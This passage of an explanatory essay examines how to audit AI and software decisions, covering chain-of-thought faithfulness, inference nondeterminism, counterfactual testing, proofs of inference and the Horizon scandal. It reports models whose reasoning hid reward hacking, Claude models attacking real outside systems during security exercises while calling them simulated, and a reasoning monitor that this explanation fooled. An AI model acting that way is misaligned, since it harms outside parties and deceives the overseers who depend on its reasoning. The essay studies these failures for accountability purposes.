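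The National Security Council responded to scrutiny in a similar way when it moved away from e-mail after Iran-Contra. Somebody had to decide on that policy, whereas in Google's run, training made wording that escaped the penalty more likely without anyone deciding that it should. An official who stops taking notes also leaves a thin file, which a reader may notice, while a model can keep writing at full length. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication on openly available models, adding one common training penalty produced models that cheated while their reasoning described solving the problem honestly.

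A model's written reasoning may become less complete even if developers train only its final answers. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that in toy settings, penalizing a model for mentioning something in its final answer also removed it from the reasoning, even when it was relevant to the task. It is too early to assume that this happens in real products. If it does, a bank that trains its model never to mention an applicant's neighborhood in letters to customers could also remove the neighborhood from the model's reasoning, even though it still affects the decision.

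### The Claude security incidents

Written reasoning has still been some of the best evidence available when a model does something harmful. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

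In July, Anthropic reported that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It inferred this from the models' reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet simulated. By September, it regretted making such strong claims based on what the models had written.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen outside machines installed it. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly showed that conclusion only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

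The investigators also edited the evidence to make the internet look more real, then reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting on its stated belief, it should have gone ahead less often. It did stop when the investigators inserted an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet and not an emulation, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

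In another incident, the written reasoning better explained the model's decision. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was permitted, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so authorization did affect its decision, consistent with its written reasoning.

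Even the Mythos 5 text was valuable, because it shows that the model had both the relevant facts and the relevant objection in front of it when it acted, whatever made it continue. At one point the model wrote that the repository's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step it wrote that uploading to the real repository would be an attack and not acceptable, then that this was probably a simulation. An investigator trying to establish whether an employee had been reckless would find a note like that very useful.

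Software can also make the mistake of taking written reasoning at face value. Anthropic tested a monitor, a second AI model that reads the first one's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one because it accepted the explanation that everything was simulated. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and models' answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. OpenAI researchers reached a broadly similar view in 2025 in *CoT Monitoring*, which found that a monitor catches far more misbehavior if it can read the reasoning as well as the actions.

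### Tasks that need the written steps

A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it. Someone who multiplies two six-digit numbers on paper needs the intermediate figures, so the paper shows most of the method, whereas someone who multiplies 7 by 8 can invent an account of the method afterwards. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind paper by Emmons and colleagues that found the same pattern in language models. In one experiment, Emmons and colleagues asked models to solve a hard science question while making the reasoning appear to concern a different science, and two Gemini models struggled to do this without a monitor noticing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether errors inserted into a model's reasoning carry through to the rest of the text, and concludes that the difficulty of the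 task affects how much the written steps matter.

This is a problem for offices that make decisions about people. Adding up three months of irregular deposits takes several steps, so the written reasoning about the man's income may well be a fair account of how the model got its figure. But a model can judge immediately whether a candidate seems suitable for an interview or a mother's story seems credible, and produce the justification afterward. The written reasoning is least informative for judgments of this kind, which people are also more likely to suspect of prejudice.

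Even in a calculation, a model's result may not follow from the steps it writes down. Barez and colleagues describe models that write a wrong intermediate figure, such as 16 for the long side of a triangle, then use the correct one, 13, a few lines later without comment. An arithmetic slip in the written reasoning therefore gives a lawyer good reason to check the result, but doesn't by itself show that the result is wrong.

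### Who holds the text

The lender may never have had the model's full reasoning. According to *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a developer's post on a Google forum, Google replaced the full reasoning of its Gemini models with a summary and supplied the original only in encrypted form. The developer suspected that Google wanted to stop competitors from learning from the full reasoning. A lender in that position can save the summary but cannot check it against the original.

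Saving only the final answer loses even more. Young searched for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress acknowledgment of the hints, but that may read too much into the gap, since the final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. Either way, an office that files the model's letter and discards its reasoning would lose most of these mentions.

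A lender that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep everything the model writes. A lender that rents a model would need a contract that gives it the full text, as with other suppliers' records. A large bank might get such a term, but a county welfare office probably wouldn't.

### What weight to give it

People already rely on models' written reasoning. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 research papers about such reasoning, and it found that 21.7% treated the reasoning as a real account of how the model works and based their methods or safety claims on it. The share was 40% among medical papers, though there were only 35 of them.

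If an institution has properly preserved the full text of a model's reasoning, a court or auditor can safely accept it as a contemporaneous record of what the model wrote. The text may still not give the cause of the decision, and what it mentions should count for more than what it omits. A lender has something serious to explain if the reasoning behind a loan refusal mentions the applicant's foreign surname, even though the mention alone doesn't prove that the surname changed the result. But the lack of any mention is hardly evidence that the surname had no effect. An institution that offers such an omission as proof of a fair decision should have to support that claim with tests on the model. It should also find out from its supplier whether anyone penalized the model's reasoning or answers for mentioning the disputed factor.

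A lender should be equally careful about copying the model's reasons into a refusal letter, because the letter has to name the factors that actually led to the refusal, and the model's explanation may not name them even if it reads well.

The man with the car loan may not need the model's written reasoning to be faithful. If the stated reason is that his other deposits were too irregular to count, he can answer with bank statements showing that a second employer pays him the same amount every other Friday.

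## Running the decision again

The lender could test the man's complaint about his second job by giving the model the same bank statements with a note that the Friday deposits are wages, and seeing whether the figure rises from $3,150 to about $3,900. A loan officer would remember the first decision, so he could only guess what he would have done if one fact had been different.

Writing in the *Journal of Legal Analysis*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) based an argument about discrimination on this difference. Discrimination is hard to prove against people because human decisions are so ambiguous. A manager who rejects a woman can point to her interview or her references, and may not know himself whether her sex mattered. With a hiring program, an investigator can change the sex on ten thousand applications and count how many results change. Kleinberg and colleagues add that algorithms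 make trade-offs between competing values easier to see. For example, a lender could calculate how many more defaults to expect if it approved more people with short credit histories.

They say the law must first put "appropriate requirements" in place. In practice, the institution must have kept the model and the data, and someone outside it must be able to run them.

A formula or scoring model takes up almost no space, so it should be easy to keep, but a lender that retrains its model every month has to keep every version. A lender that rents a language model can't keep a copy, because the AI company holds the model.

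The second run must use the data as it stood on the day of the original decision, not a fresh credit report. To study discrimination, investigators also need to know which group each applicant belongs to. American lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, so investigators often have to estimate it from names and addresses.

Outside access is the weakest of the three. Few institutions offer it voluntarily, and one that runs the tests itself can choose which results to show. Kleinberg and colleagues are probably right that software can be easier to examine than a person, but an institution loses that advantage if it keeps no records and gives outsiders no access.

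### When a second run matches the first

A rule-based program gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, rules and date. The date matters because a program that counts back 90 days from today covers a different period when it is run later. Replaying the decision would have settled the case of the homeless woman in Colorado in a few minutes. Staff could have rerun her case three times, once with the length of her stay corrected, once without the stay and once with a different answer about begging, to see which change made the program classify her as homeless.

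A saved score is just as dependable. The invented credit formula will give the woman 476 points as long as the lender keeps the formula and her data.

A hosted language model is much less dependable, partly by design. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random, favoring the more likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token. At higher settings, it can repeat the draw by reusing a saved seed, the number that starts its random-number generator. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the probabilities themselves can also shift between runs.

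The results shift because computers round, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does so many additions that their order occasionally changes which token is most likely.

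### A thousand identical requests

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order of additions changes because a server processes many users' requests together, in a batch, and divides up the additions according to the size of the batch. A person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Engineers had often blamed the chips, since a chip does thousands of calculations in parallel and they may finish in any sequence. The paper showed that this explanation was mostly wrong, because a chip that repeats the same multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

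The lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City" as his birthplace. This difference was harmless because both are true. But each token depends on the text before it, and a model given a man's bank statements might call his deposits "regular" in one run and "irregular" in another, which could change the rest of its answer.

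The lab fixed the problem by rewriting the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers then came out the same, but the new operations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement.

Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Operators have to switch it on, and few seem to do so for ordinary customers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing a repeatable answer could slow down the others in its batch, cutting the server's output by 56%. It suggests that this may be why the method is still used mostly for debugging and verification.

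Batches aren't the only cause. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent its requests one at a time, so batches couldn't vary, and studied what happens when a server reuses its work on text it has already processed, such as a lender's standing instructions. This reuse also changes how the server groups its calculations.

The extra time needed to make answers repeatable has since fallen a good deal. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 math problems, or 2.5%. The existing repeatable modes took between about 1.6 and 10 times as long per token as normal service. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, a delay that a lender could easily accept. But it needs a longer record than the "settings" row of the car-loan table, because an exact replay depends on the build of the serving software, the type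 and number of chips, and a set of values that the operator fixes in advance, as well as the prompt, the seed and the model.

All of this assumes that the model has not changed. An AI company can change what runs behind a product name, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that customers of a closed model cannot check the version, its numerical precision, the hidden prompt or how much reasoning they are getting. A lender can ask for a dated version, but companies retire those, possibly before an appeal is decided. A downloadable model avoids this problem because the lender can keep a copy for as long as it likes.

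Agents are even harder to replay, because the world they act on has changed since the original decision. If the welfare agent asks the employer for wages again, it may get a different reply, so the investigator has to give it the saved one. If the agent asks a slightly different question the second time, there is no saved reply to use.

### Ninety-three denials and seven approvals

Suppose a welfare office uses a hosted model to read applications for emergency rent money and answer "approve" or "deny". The model denies a woman's application. Her lawyer persuades the office to submit the same prompt to the same version of the model 100 more times. The model denies the application in 93 runs and approves it in 7.

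The lawyer has learned that the woman's file did not determine the result. Someone with an identical file has perhaps a 7% chance of getting the money, though with only 100 runs the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Whichever answer is right, this variation is a fault because the office is supposed to treat like cases alike. A caseworker's decisions presumably varied too, but nobody could have measured by how much for a single case.

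The lawyer still doesn't know which answer is right. Most runs can agree and still be wrong, since Colorado's program would have made the same mistake 100 times out of 100. The replay also doesn't show why the original run denied her. The 93 denials may give several different written reasons, and the original run may not have followed any of them. The 7% describes the system on the day of the replay, and her odds may have been different on the day of the decision if the provider changed something between the two.

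The replay would have been more informative if all 100 runs had approved her. Denials would then have been rare, if they occurred at all, and the lawyer would have had good grounds to suspect that the office had used a different prompt or version, or that someone had changed the result afterwards.

Before deciding, an office could look for unstable cases by running each application several times and sending any with mixed results to a caseworker. Five runs would catch a case like this woman's only about 30% of the time, and twenty runs about 77%. The office would have to record every run in a log that it can't quietly alter. Otherwise, an official who wanted a denial could keep running the model until it gave one.

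### Tests that the affected person chooses

A counterfactual test reruns the system with one input changed to see whether the decision changes. Stewart proposes a legal right to such tests, which he calls counterfactual interrogation. Under his proposal, a loan applicant would choose which input to change, such as her name, whereas in a counterfactual explanation the lender chooses.

Anyone who received an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part would have 30 days to ask for access. The person could then submit up to 50 altered versions of the application and receive a score, a margin of error and a percentile rank for each, but nothing about the model's workings. The institution would have to use the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favor the applicant, much as courts presume that lost evidence would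 have hurt the party that should have preserved it.

A test would give grounds for appeal if a change that should not matter reversed the decision, moved the applicant by more than 15 percentile points, or moved someone near the cutoff by more than 5. Three changes that all pointed to a known kind of discrimination would also be enough. The institution would then have to justify the difference to the body hearing the appeal, which could be an existing agency.

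In Stewart's worked example, a hiring program rejects Maria, aged 58, for an engineering job because she scored 0.42 and needed 0.60.

| Change to Maria's application | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| Name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 |

Most of these results are open to dispute. Spring Boot and REST are newer tools than J2EE and SOAP, so the last change alters the skills Maria claims, and an employer may have a good reason to care. "Full-stack" is also a different kind of work from "enterprise". A graduation year of 2011 does not fit well with 25 years of experience. The new name changes both Maria's sex and her apparent ethnicity, so it can't show which one the program responded to. The name change is the only one with no bearing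 on her ability to do the job, and it would still have left her just below the cutoff. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes are equivalent and leaves that decision to the person hearing the appeal. Applicants should get help designing their tests, and he proposes standard sets of changes that would run automatically.

Language models raise a further difficulty because their answers can vary at random. If the woman who applied for rent money spent her 50 tests on changes as trivial as an extra space, the model would still have a 7% chance of approving her each time. The chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%. Stewart's rule about reversed decisions would therefore give almost everyone in her position grounds for appeal, without showing what had caused the reversal. He allows for random variation of 2 to 5 percentile points in scores, an estimate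 based on informal tests, but this allowance can't be applied to a system that only answers yes or no. The solution is to repeat each test. If the model approved her in 2 of 25 runs under her own name and in 12 of 25 under another, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

Institutions object that people who can test a system will learn to game it. For loans and jobs the danger seems modest, because a lender can still check an applicant's income and debts against outside records. It is serious for fraud detection, where a thief could use 50 free attempts to find out which transactions escape notice. Stewart proposes that licensed representatives or regulators run the tests in such fields. He also points out that civil rights groups have long sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords to detect discrimination, and that this has not led to widespread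 gaming.

An institution could also cheat by recognizing the standard tests and treating them more favorably than real applications, much as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits that use unfamiliar changes, and a log of any difference between how the system handles tests and real cases.

He is too confident about trade secrets. He estimates that 50 queries would explore less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical system and could not reveal how it decides. That may be true of a complicated model, but the invented credit formula has only three weights and a starting value of 600. A rival could submit one application, then change each of the three factors in turn, and work out the formula from the four scores. For a plain weighted sum of 40 factors, the rival would need 41 scores. A lender could prevent this by returning only "approved" or "refused",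 or by letting only a neutral tester see the scores. A benefits office has no competitors, but the vendor that sold it the program may.

Running 50 more queries costs very little. The larger expenses are keeping old versions working and paying people to hear appeals. Stewart compares the right to credit report disputes, which cost $5 to $10 each to handle and are filed each year by about 4% of Americans with active credit. Contested tests would probably cost more, because someone has to judge whether a difference in treatment was legitimate, while a credit bureau only has to verify a fact. The number of appeals also depends heavily on the threshold. Stewart estimates that about 40% of changes would trigger a review at a threshold of 10 percentile points, and about 8% at 20.

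### Sealing the rule in advance

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) considers tests of this kind the weakest way to examine software, because a change in the output does not reveal the mechanism behind it. It doesn't consider publishing the program a solution either. A tax agency cannot publish its rule for choosing whom to audit without helping people evade it. Even if it did, a taxpayer might still wonder whether the rule had picked him or an official had, out of spite.

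The method starts with a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Before deciding any cases, the agency hashes its rule together with a secret random number (the key) and publishes the hash, for instance in the *Federal Register*. The hash keeps the rule secret but also commits the agency to it, so if a court orders the agency to disclose the rule and the key, the judge will see the rule as it stood on the date of publication.

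The agency then has to show that it followed the sealed rule in a particular case. For this, Kroll and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Imagine a color-blind man holding a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. A friend who can see color tells him each time whether he swapped them. Someone guessing would get 20 rounds right about once in a million attempts. The man is eventually convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

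In the credit example, the lender would seal its weights and pass mark in January. When it refused the woman in March, it would seal the data it had used about her and give her the key to that envelope. A proof would show that the January rule, applied to the data in her envelope, produces a refusal. She would not learn the weights, but she could open her envelope and would find the 60% where she expected 24%.

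If a rule involves chance, as a visa lottery does, the method also has to show that the agency did not choose the random numbers to get the results it wanted.

### Proofs for language models in 2026

Proofs of this kind are practical for a short formula, but until recently they were impractical for large language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it checks only selected parts of the calculation, which gives a weaker guarantee.

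Two much more capable systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, Help Net Security, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times normal inference. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system and compares the two. FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters and keeps its weights hidden, but it works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, which is probably too short for three months of bank statements. By default, each proof covers a single token, and FlashProve doesn't check random sampling.

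Sable proves a whole reply, including the random draws. On one graphics chip, proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but the expense is trivial next to the other costs of a car loan. The proof is not zero-knowledge, so Solberg recommends it for auditors and for models whose weights are already public. It also applies only to a version of the model that calculates entirely in whole numbers, and that version's most likely token matched the original's in only 86.3% of positions. The lender would have to test the whole-number version and then use it to make its real decisions.

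If a public model uses whole-number arithmetic, an auditor who has the data and suitable hardware may not need a proof. The order of additions doesn't affect the result, so the auditor can rerun the decision and expect an identical result with a fraction of the computation a proof requires. Proofs matter more when the model is secret or the auditor lacks the hardware, but proofs for secret models are still at the prototype stage.

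A lender that uses a language model has to commit to the prompt as well as the weights, because the prompt may contain its actual lending policy. If it commits only to the weights, it can tell the model to count income from second jobs one day and ignore it the next, and still prove that both answers came from the promised model.

Kroll and colleagues want these proofs to establish "procedural regularity", meaning that the institution announced its rules in advance and applied them consistently. They say this does not make the rules good policy. Colorado could have sealed the rule that ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid coverage and proved, patient by patient, that it had applied the rule correctly. A proof can also show, for instance, that a lending formula has no input for race, but the formula may still use neighborhood, which can stand in for race. To judge whether a rule is lawful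 or fair, someone with the authority to reject it has to unseal the rule and read it, or at least see how it treats different groups of people.

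## Cross-examination when the witness is a machine

Suppose the New York caseworker's doubt had come from a neighbor, who told the office that a man was living with the mother and supporting her. At the hearing, the mother's lawyer could test the neighbor's perception by asking how often she had seen him and in what light, and her memory by asking which months this was. The lawyer could also ask what she meant by "living with her," since that might mean two nights a week, and whether the two women had been fighting over noise, which might give the neighbor a reason to lie.

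Lawyers call these four weaknesses perception, memory, clarity and sincerity, and use cross-examination to expose them. Courts keep out many secondhand statements, known as hearsay, largely because nobody can cross-examine a person who isn't there. Software can go wrong in similar ways, but lawyers need other means to find out.

### The right to question a witness

In *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court made cross-examination part of the welfare hearing. New York City had let recipients write to the reviewing official but not appear before him. Justice William Brennan thought letters inadequate, because many recipients could not write well and a letter did not let them adjust their argument to what the official seemed to find important. He also did not trust caseworkers to present the recipient's side, since they had usually gathered the facts against the recipient.

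In criminal trials the right is stronger, because the Sixth Amendment entitles the accused "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors played the jury a recording of a wife's statement to police about a stabbing by her husband. She did not testify, and the state courts allowed the recording because it seemed trustworthy. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that the Constitution requires such a statement to be tested by cross-examination, even if a judge already considers it reliable. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Court applied this rule to laboratory certificates stating that a substance was cocaine. By five votes to four, it required the analyst to testify, partly because questioning can expose incompetence as well as fraud.

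Cross-examination failed to expose faked test results at the Massachusetts laboratory that had issued the certificates. Annie Dookhan, a chemist there, testified in many cases while faking results, and no defense lawyer caught her. Her colleagues had noticed that she got through an implausible number of samples. In 2017, prosecutors dropped more than 21,000 drug cases she had worked on.

American courts have mostly declined to extend the right of cross-examination to machines. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), the Fourth Circuit held that printouts from machines that had analyzed a driver's blood were not statements by the technicians who ran them, so the technicians did not have to appear. The ruling has some logic, since the technicians knew the driver's alcohol level only from the printouts. But the only person the driver could question about the figure was a laboratory director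 who had not run the test.

### What to ask instead

The law professor Andrea Roth set out the main alternative in *Machine Testimony* (2017). She argues that some machine output, like testimony, depends on the credibility of its source, and that a machine can therefore be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment. She calls the errors that can make a machine false by design, inarticulate or analytically unsound "black box dangers". The table applies her idea to the four human weaknesses and adds a fifth, poor judgment, which matters most with expert witnesses.

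| Weakness in a person | Counterpart in software | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Wrong or missing input, such as readings from a badly calibrated sensor | The input data and calibration records |
| Memory | Data that somebody lost, overwrote or changed | Logs, and a list of who could alter the data |
| Clarity | A correct output that people misread, such as a score of 0.8 | Documentation, and questions to the designer |
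| Sincerity | A program that its makers built to mislead, such as Volkswagen's emissions software | Source code, and tests that the makers did not expect |
| Judgment | A coding mistake, or a method used where it does not work | Source code, validation studies and error rates |

Source code is the program as its programmers wrote it, and a reviewer can find a mistake there that no test triggered. A validation study runs the program on samples for which researchers already know the answers, and it gives an error rate only for samples like those. In 2016, President Obama's science advisers judged that certain DNA programs had been shown to be reliable on mixtures from up to three people, if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Good results on such mixtures are weak evidence that a program is reliable on a mixture from five people.

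A second program can also be used to check the first. In a 2016 New York murder case, one DNA program linked the defendant, Oral Hillary, to a sample from the victim's fingernail, while another gave an inconclusive result from the same data. The judge excluded the first program's result because the local laboratory had not validated the program, and later acquitted Hillary.

Roth's proposals include pretrial access to the machine, rules on its design and operation, jury instructions and, in some cases, a requirement of corroboration. A later essay by Roth, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, points out that evidence law offers too little scrutiny of any source a lawyer cannot usefully cross-examine, including animals such as drug-sniffing dogs and people who are absent from court. Welton (2024), in the *Stanford Law Review*, works out which kinds of access would be most useful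 for which kinds of machine, in answer to judges who think confronting a machine is impossible or impractical. Breath testers, for instance, need calibration, unlike DNA programs.

### Breath tests, DNA software and home care

In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered whether prosecutors could rely on the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing device. The manufacturer, Dräger, first resisted releasing the source code and then agreed to let outside firms review it. The defendants' reviewers reported, among many other complaints, that the program averaged the first two in a series of readings, then averaged that result with the third, and so on. With invented readings of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10:

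ordinary average: (0.06 + 0.08 + 0.10) ÷ 3 = 0.08
running method: (0.06 + 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.07, then (0.07 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.085

The last reading counts for half the total. The court still found the device generally reliable, but the review had also exposed a plain mistake. When the first two breath samples disagreed and the police took a third, the program could report a wrong final figure because the programmers had not set aside enough memory for the extra readings. The court ordered a correction.

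The code review could not show whether people had maintained the devices properly. In 2018, the same court threw out more than 20,000 Alcotest results because a state police sergeant had skipped a temperature check while calibrating the devices and falsely certified that he had done it.

*State v. Pickett* (2021) concerned TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixtures of several people's DNA. It calculates how many times more probable the mixture is if the suspect contributed to it than if a random person did. TrueAllele had linked Corey Pickett to a gun and a mask that police recovered after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Its maker, Cybergenetics, would let a defense expert see the roughly 170,000 lines of code only under strict conditions, such as taking notes by hand and accepting liability of $1 million for a leak. The company argued that its validation studies made a review unnecessary,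 and that a review would take eight and a half years at ten lines an hour. New Jersey's appeals court granted the defense access under a protective order. Many of the studies had authors with ties to the company, and the court was not satisfied with the studies because software can contain bugs even when the method behind it is sound.

A case in New York City supported that concern. In 2016, a federal judge ordered the city's laboratory to release the code of its own DNA program. A defense expert then found that the program discarded some of the data, a step the laboratory had not disclosed.

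In the Arkansas home-care case, the recipients' lawyers benefited from both questioning officials and inspecting the algorithm. The algorithm used about 60 facts from a nurse's assessment to sort disabled people into groups, each with a set number of hours of care. Officials told the court that they did not understand it, in effect admitting that nobody at the agency could have been checking its results. During the litigation, the lawyers also learned that a software contractor had installed a version that ignored diabetes, and that it miscoded cerebral palsy. The second error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Recipients could not have found either error from a letter, and officials could not have disclosed errors they did not know about.

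### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, self-employed people who run most branches under contract, entered each sale, pension payment and delivery of cash, and Horizon calculated how much money the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster liable for the shortfall.

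Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015, the screen at a Scottish branch appeared to freeze while someone was recording a delivery of £8,000. The user pressed Enter repeatedly, and Horizon recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000. The accounts then showed a shortfall of £24,000.

Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, counts more than 900 convictions in the Post Office Horizon cases. According to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year before Horizon, and the rate then rose by 766%, which works out at about 52 a year. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, since English law allows private prosecutions. It was therefore the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor, and it controlled access to most of the evidence.

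Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing £74,609. Unlike many subpostmasters, who pleaded guilty to lesser charges, she challenged Horizon's reliability in court. She had an expert, and her barrister cross-examined a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, about possible faults. The trial went ahead without additional Fujitsu records that her lawyers had repeatedly requested. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

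Days before the trial began, a Post Office lawyer had received a note by Jenkins about a bug that made Horizon's accounts disagree with the figures shown to branches. Notes of a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff recorded a warning that news of the bug could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon". The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra had used, so it did not explain her shortfall. Her barrister could still have confronted Jenkins with it, but neither organisation disclosed it to her.

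In July 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had known of bugs but not mentioned them in his evidence, and that this put past convictions in doubt. Jenkins later told a public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. The Post Office did not pass Clarke's advice to Misra or the others who needed it. In August 2013, Clarke wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's problems.

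The faults came out in a civil case that 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, brought against the Post Office with money from a litigation funder. After initial resistance, their expert obtained Fujitsu's internal log of known errors and thousands of its engineers' fault reports. He could then match what engineers had written at the time with shortfalls in branches. A former Fujitsu engineer also testified that staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had publicly denied. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, compared the Post Office's position to insisting that the earth is flat. He found that bugs had caused shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust.

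In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, finding that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024, but some cases fell outside that law. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's help and has been slow to review the cases.

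Misra had the cross-examination that the court in *Crawford* valued so highly, but it failed because her barrister had too little to ask about. The claimants in 2019 succeeded largely because they had the fault reports before cross-examination, which is hard for one defendant to arrange. In the House of Lords, Lord Beamish estimated that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million defending Horizon.

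### The presumption that computers work

Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to prove that the computer had been working properly. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office told a law reform consultation in 1995 that this was "somewhat onerous" for prosecutors. After Parliament repealed the section, courts in England and Wales fell back on a common-law presumption that a computer operated correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Judges had developed the presumption for mechanical devices such as traffic lights, whose failures are usually visible, but a subpostmaster had no way to tell that a plausible total on the screen was wrong.

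It is less clear how much harm the presumption did by itself. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, by a journalist who has covered the case for years, notes that to his knowledge nobody ever quoted it in proceedings against a subpostmaster. It may still have helped prosecutors by sparing them a step. But the old rule, section 69, was also a weak safeguard. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills at a Marks & Spencer were working. Fujitsu employees gave statements vouching for Horizon even after the repeal, and they would presumably have signed the certificate section 69 required. Misra needed Fujitsu's fault records more than another assurance that Horizon worked.

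The government asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project, proposed three levels of scrutiny for different kinds of computer evidence, with the burden of proof on the prosecution. In March 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. The amendment would have let a court admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. In the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Arbuthnot said he understood that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He also cited the minister's letter to him about other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols,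 and the criminal courts in both countries continue to function.

The supporters withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law without it. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which took effect on October 5, contain nothing about computer evidence. The presumption therefore still appears to be in force despite the scandal.

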